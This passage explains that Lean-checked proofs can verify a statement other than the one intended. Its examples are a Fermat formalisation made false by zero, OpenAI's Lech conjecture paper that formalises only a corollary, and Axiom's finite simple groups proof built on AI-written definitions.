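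Someone must still check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and all four are natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the statement, but it would reject any attempted proof.

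A proof can be correct but prove a different statement from the one a reader expects. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, one of which presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The paper comes with Lean code, but the main theorem in that code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Lean has therefore verified the corollary, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in itself, but not the full conjecture. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code for these results did, but a reader who hears only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that its main theorem has been verified.

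Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the blog's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that the proof succeeded. This is reasonable, because a small error in the statement of a deep theorem usually makes it false, and then no proof exists. But an error can also make a theorem trivial. If the Fermat statement required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, it would cover no cases, and a one-line proof would compile.
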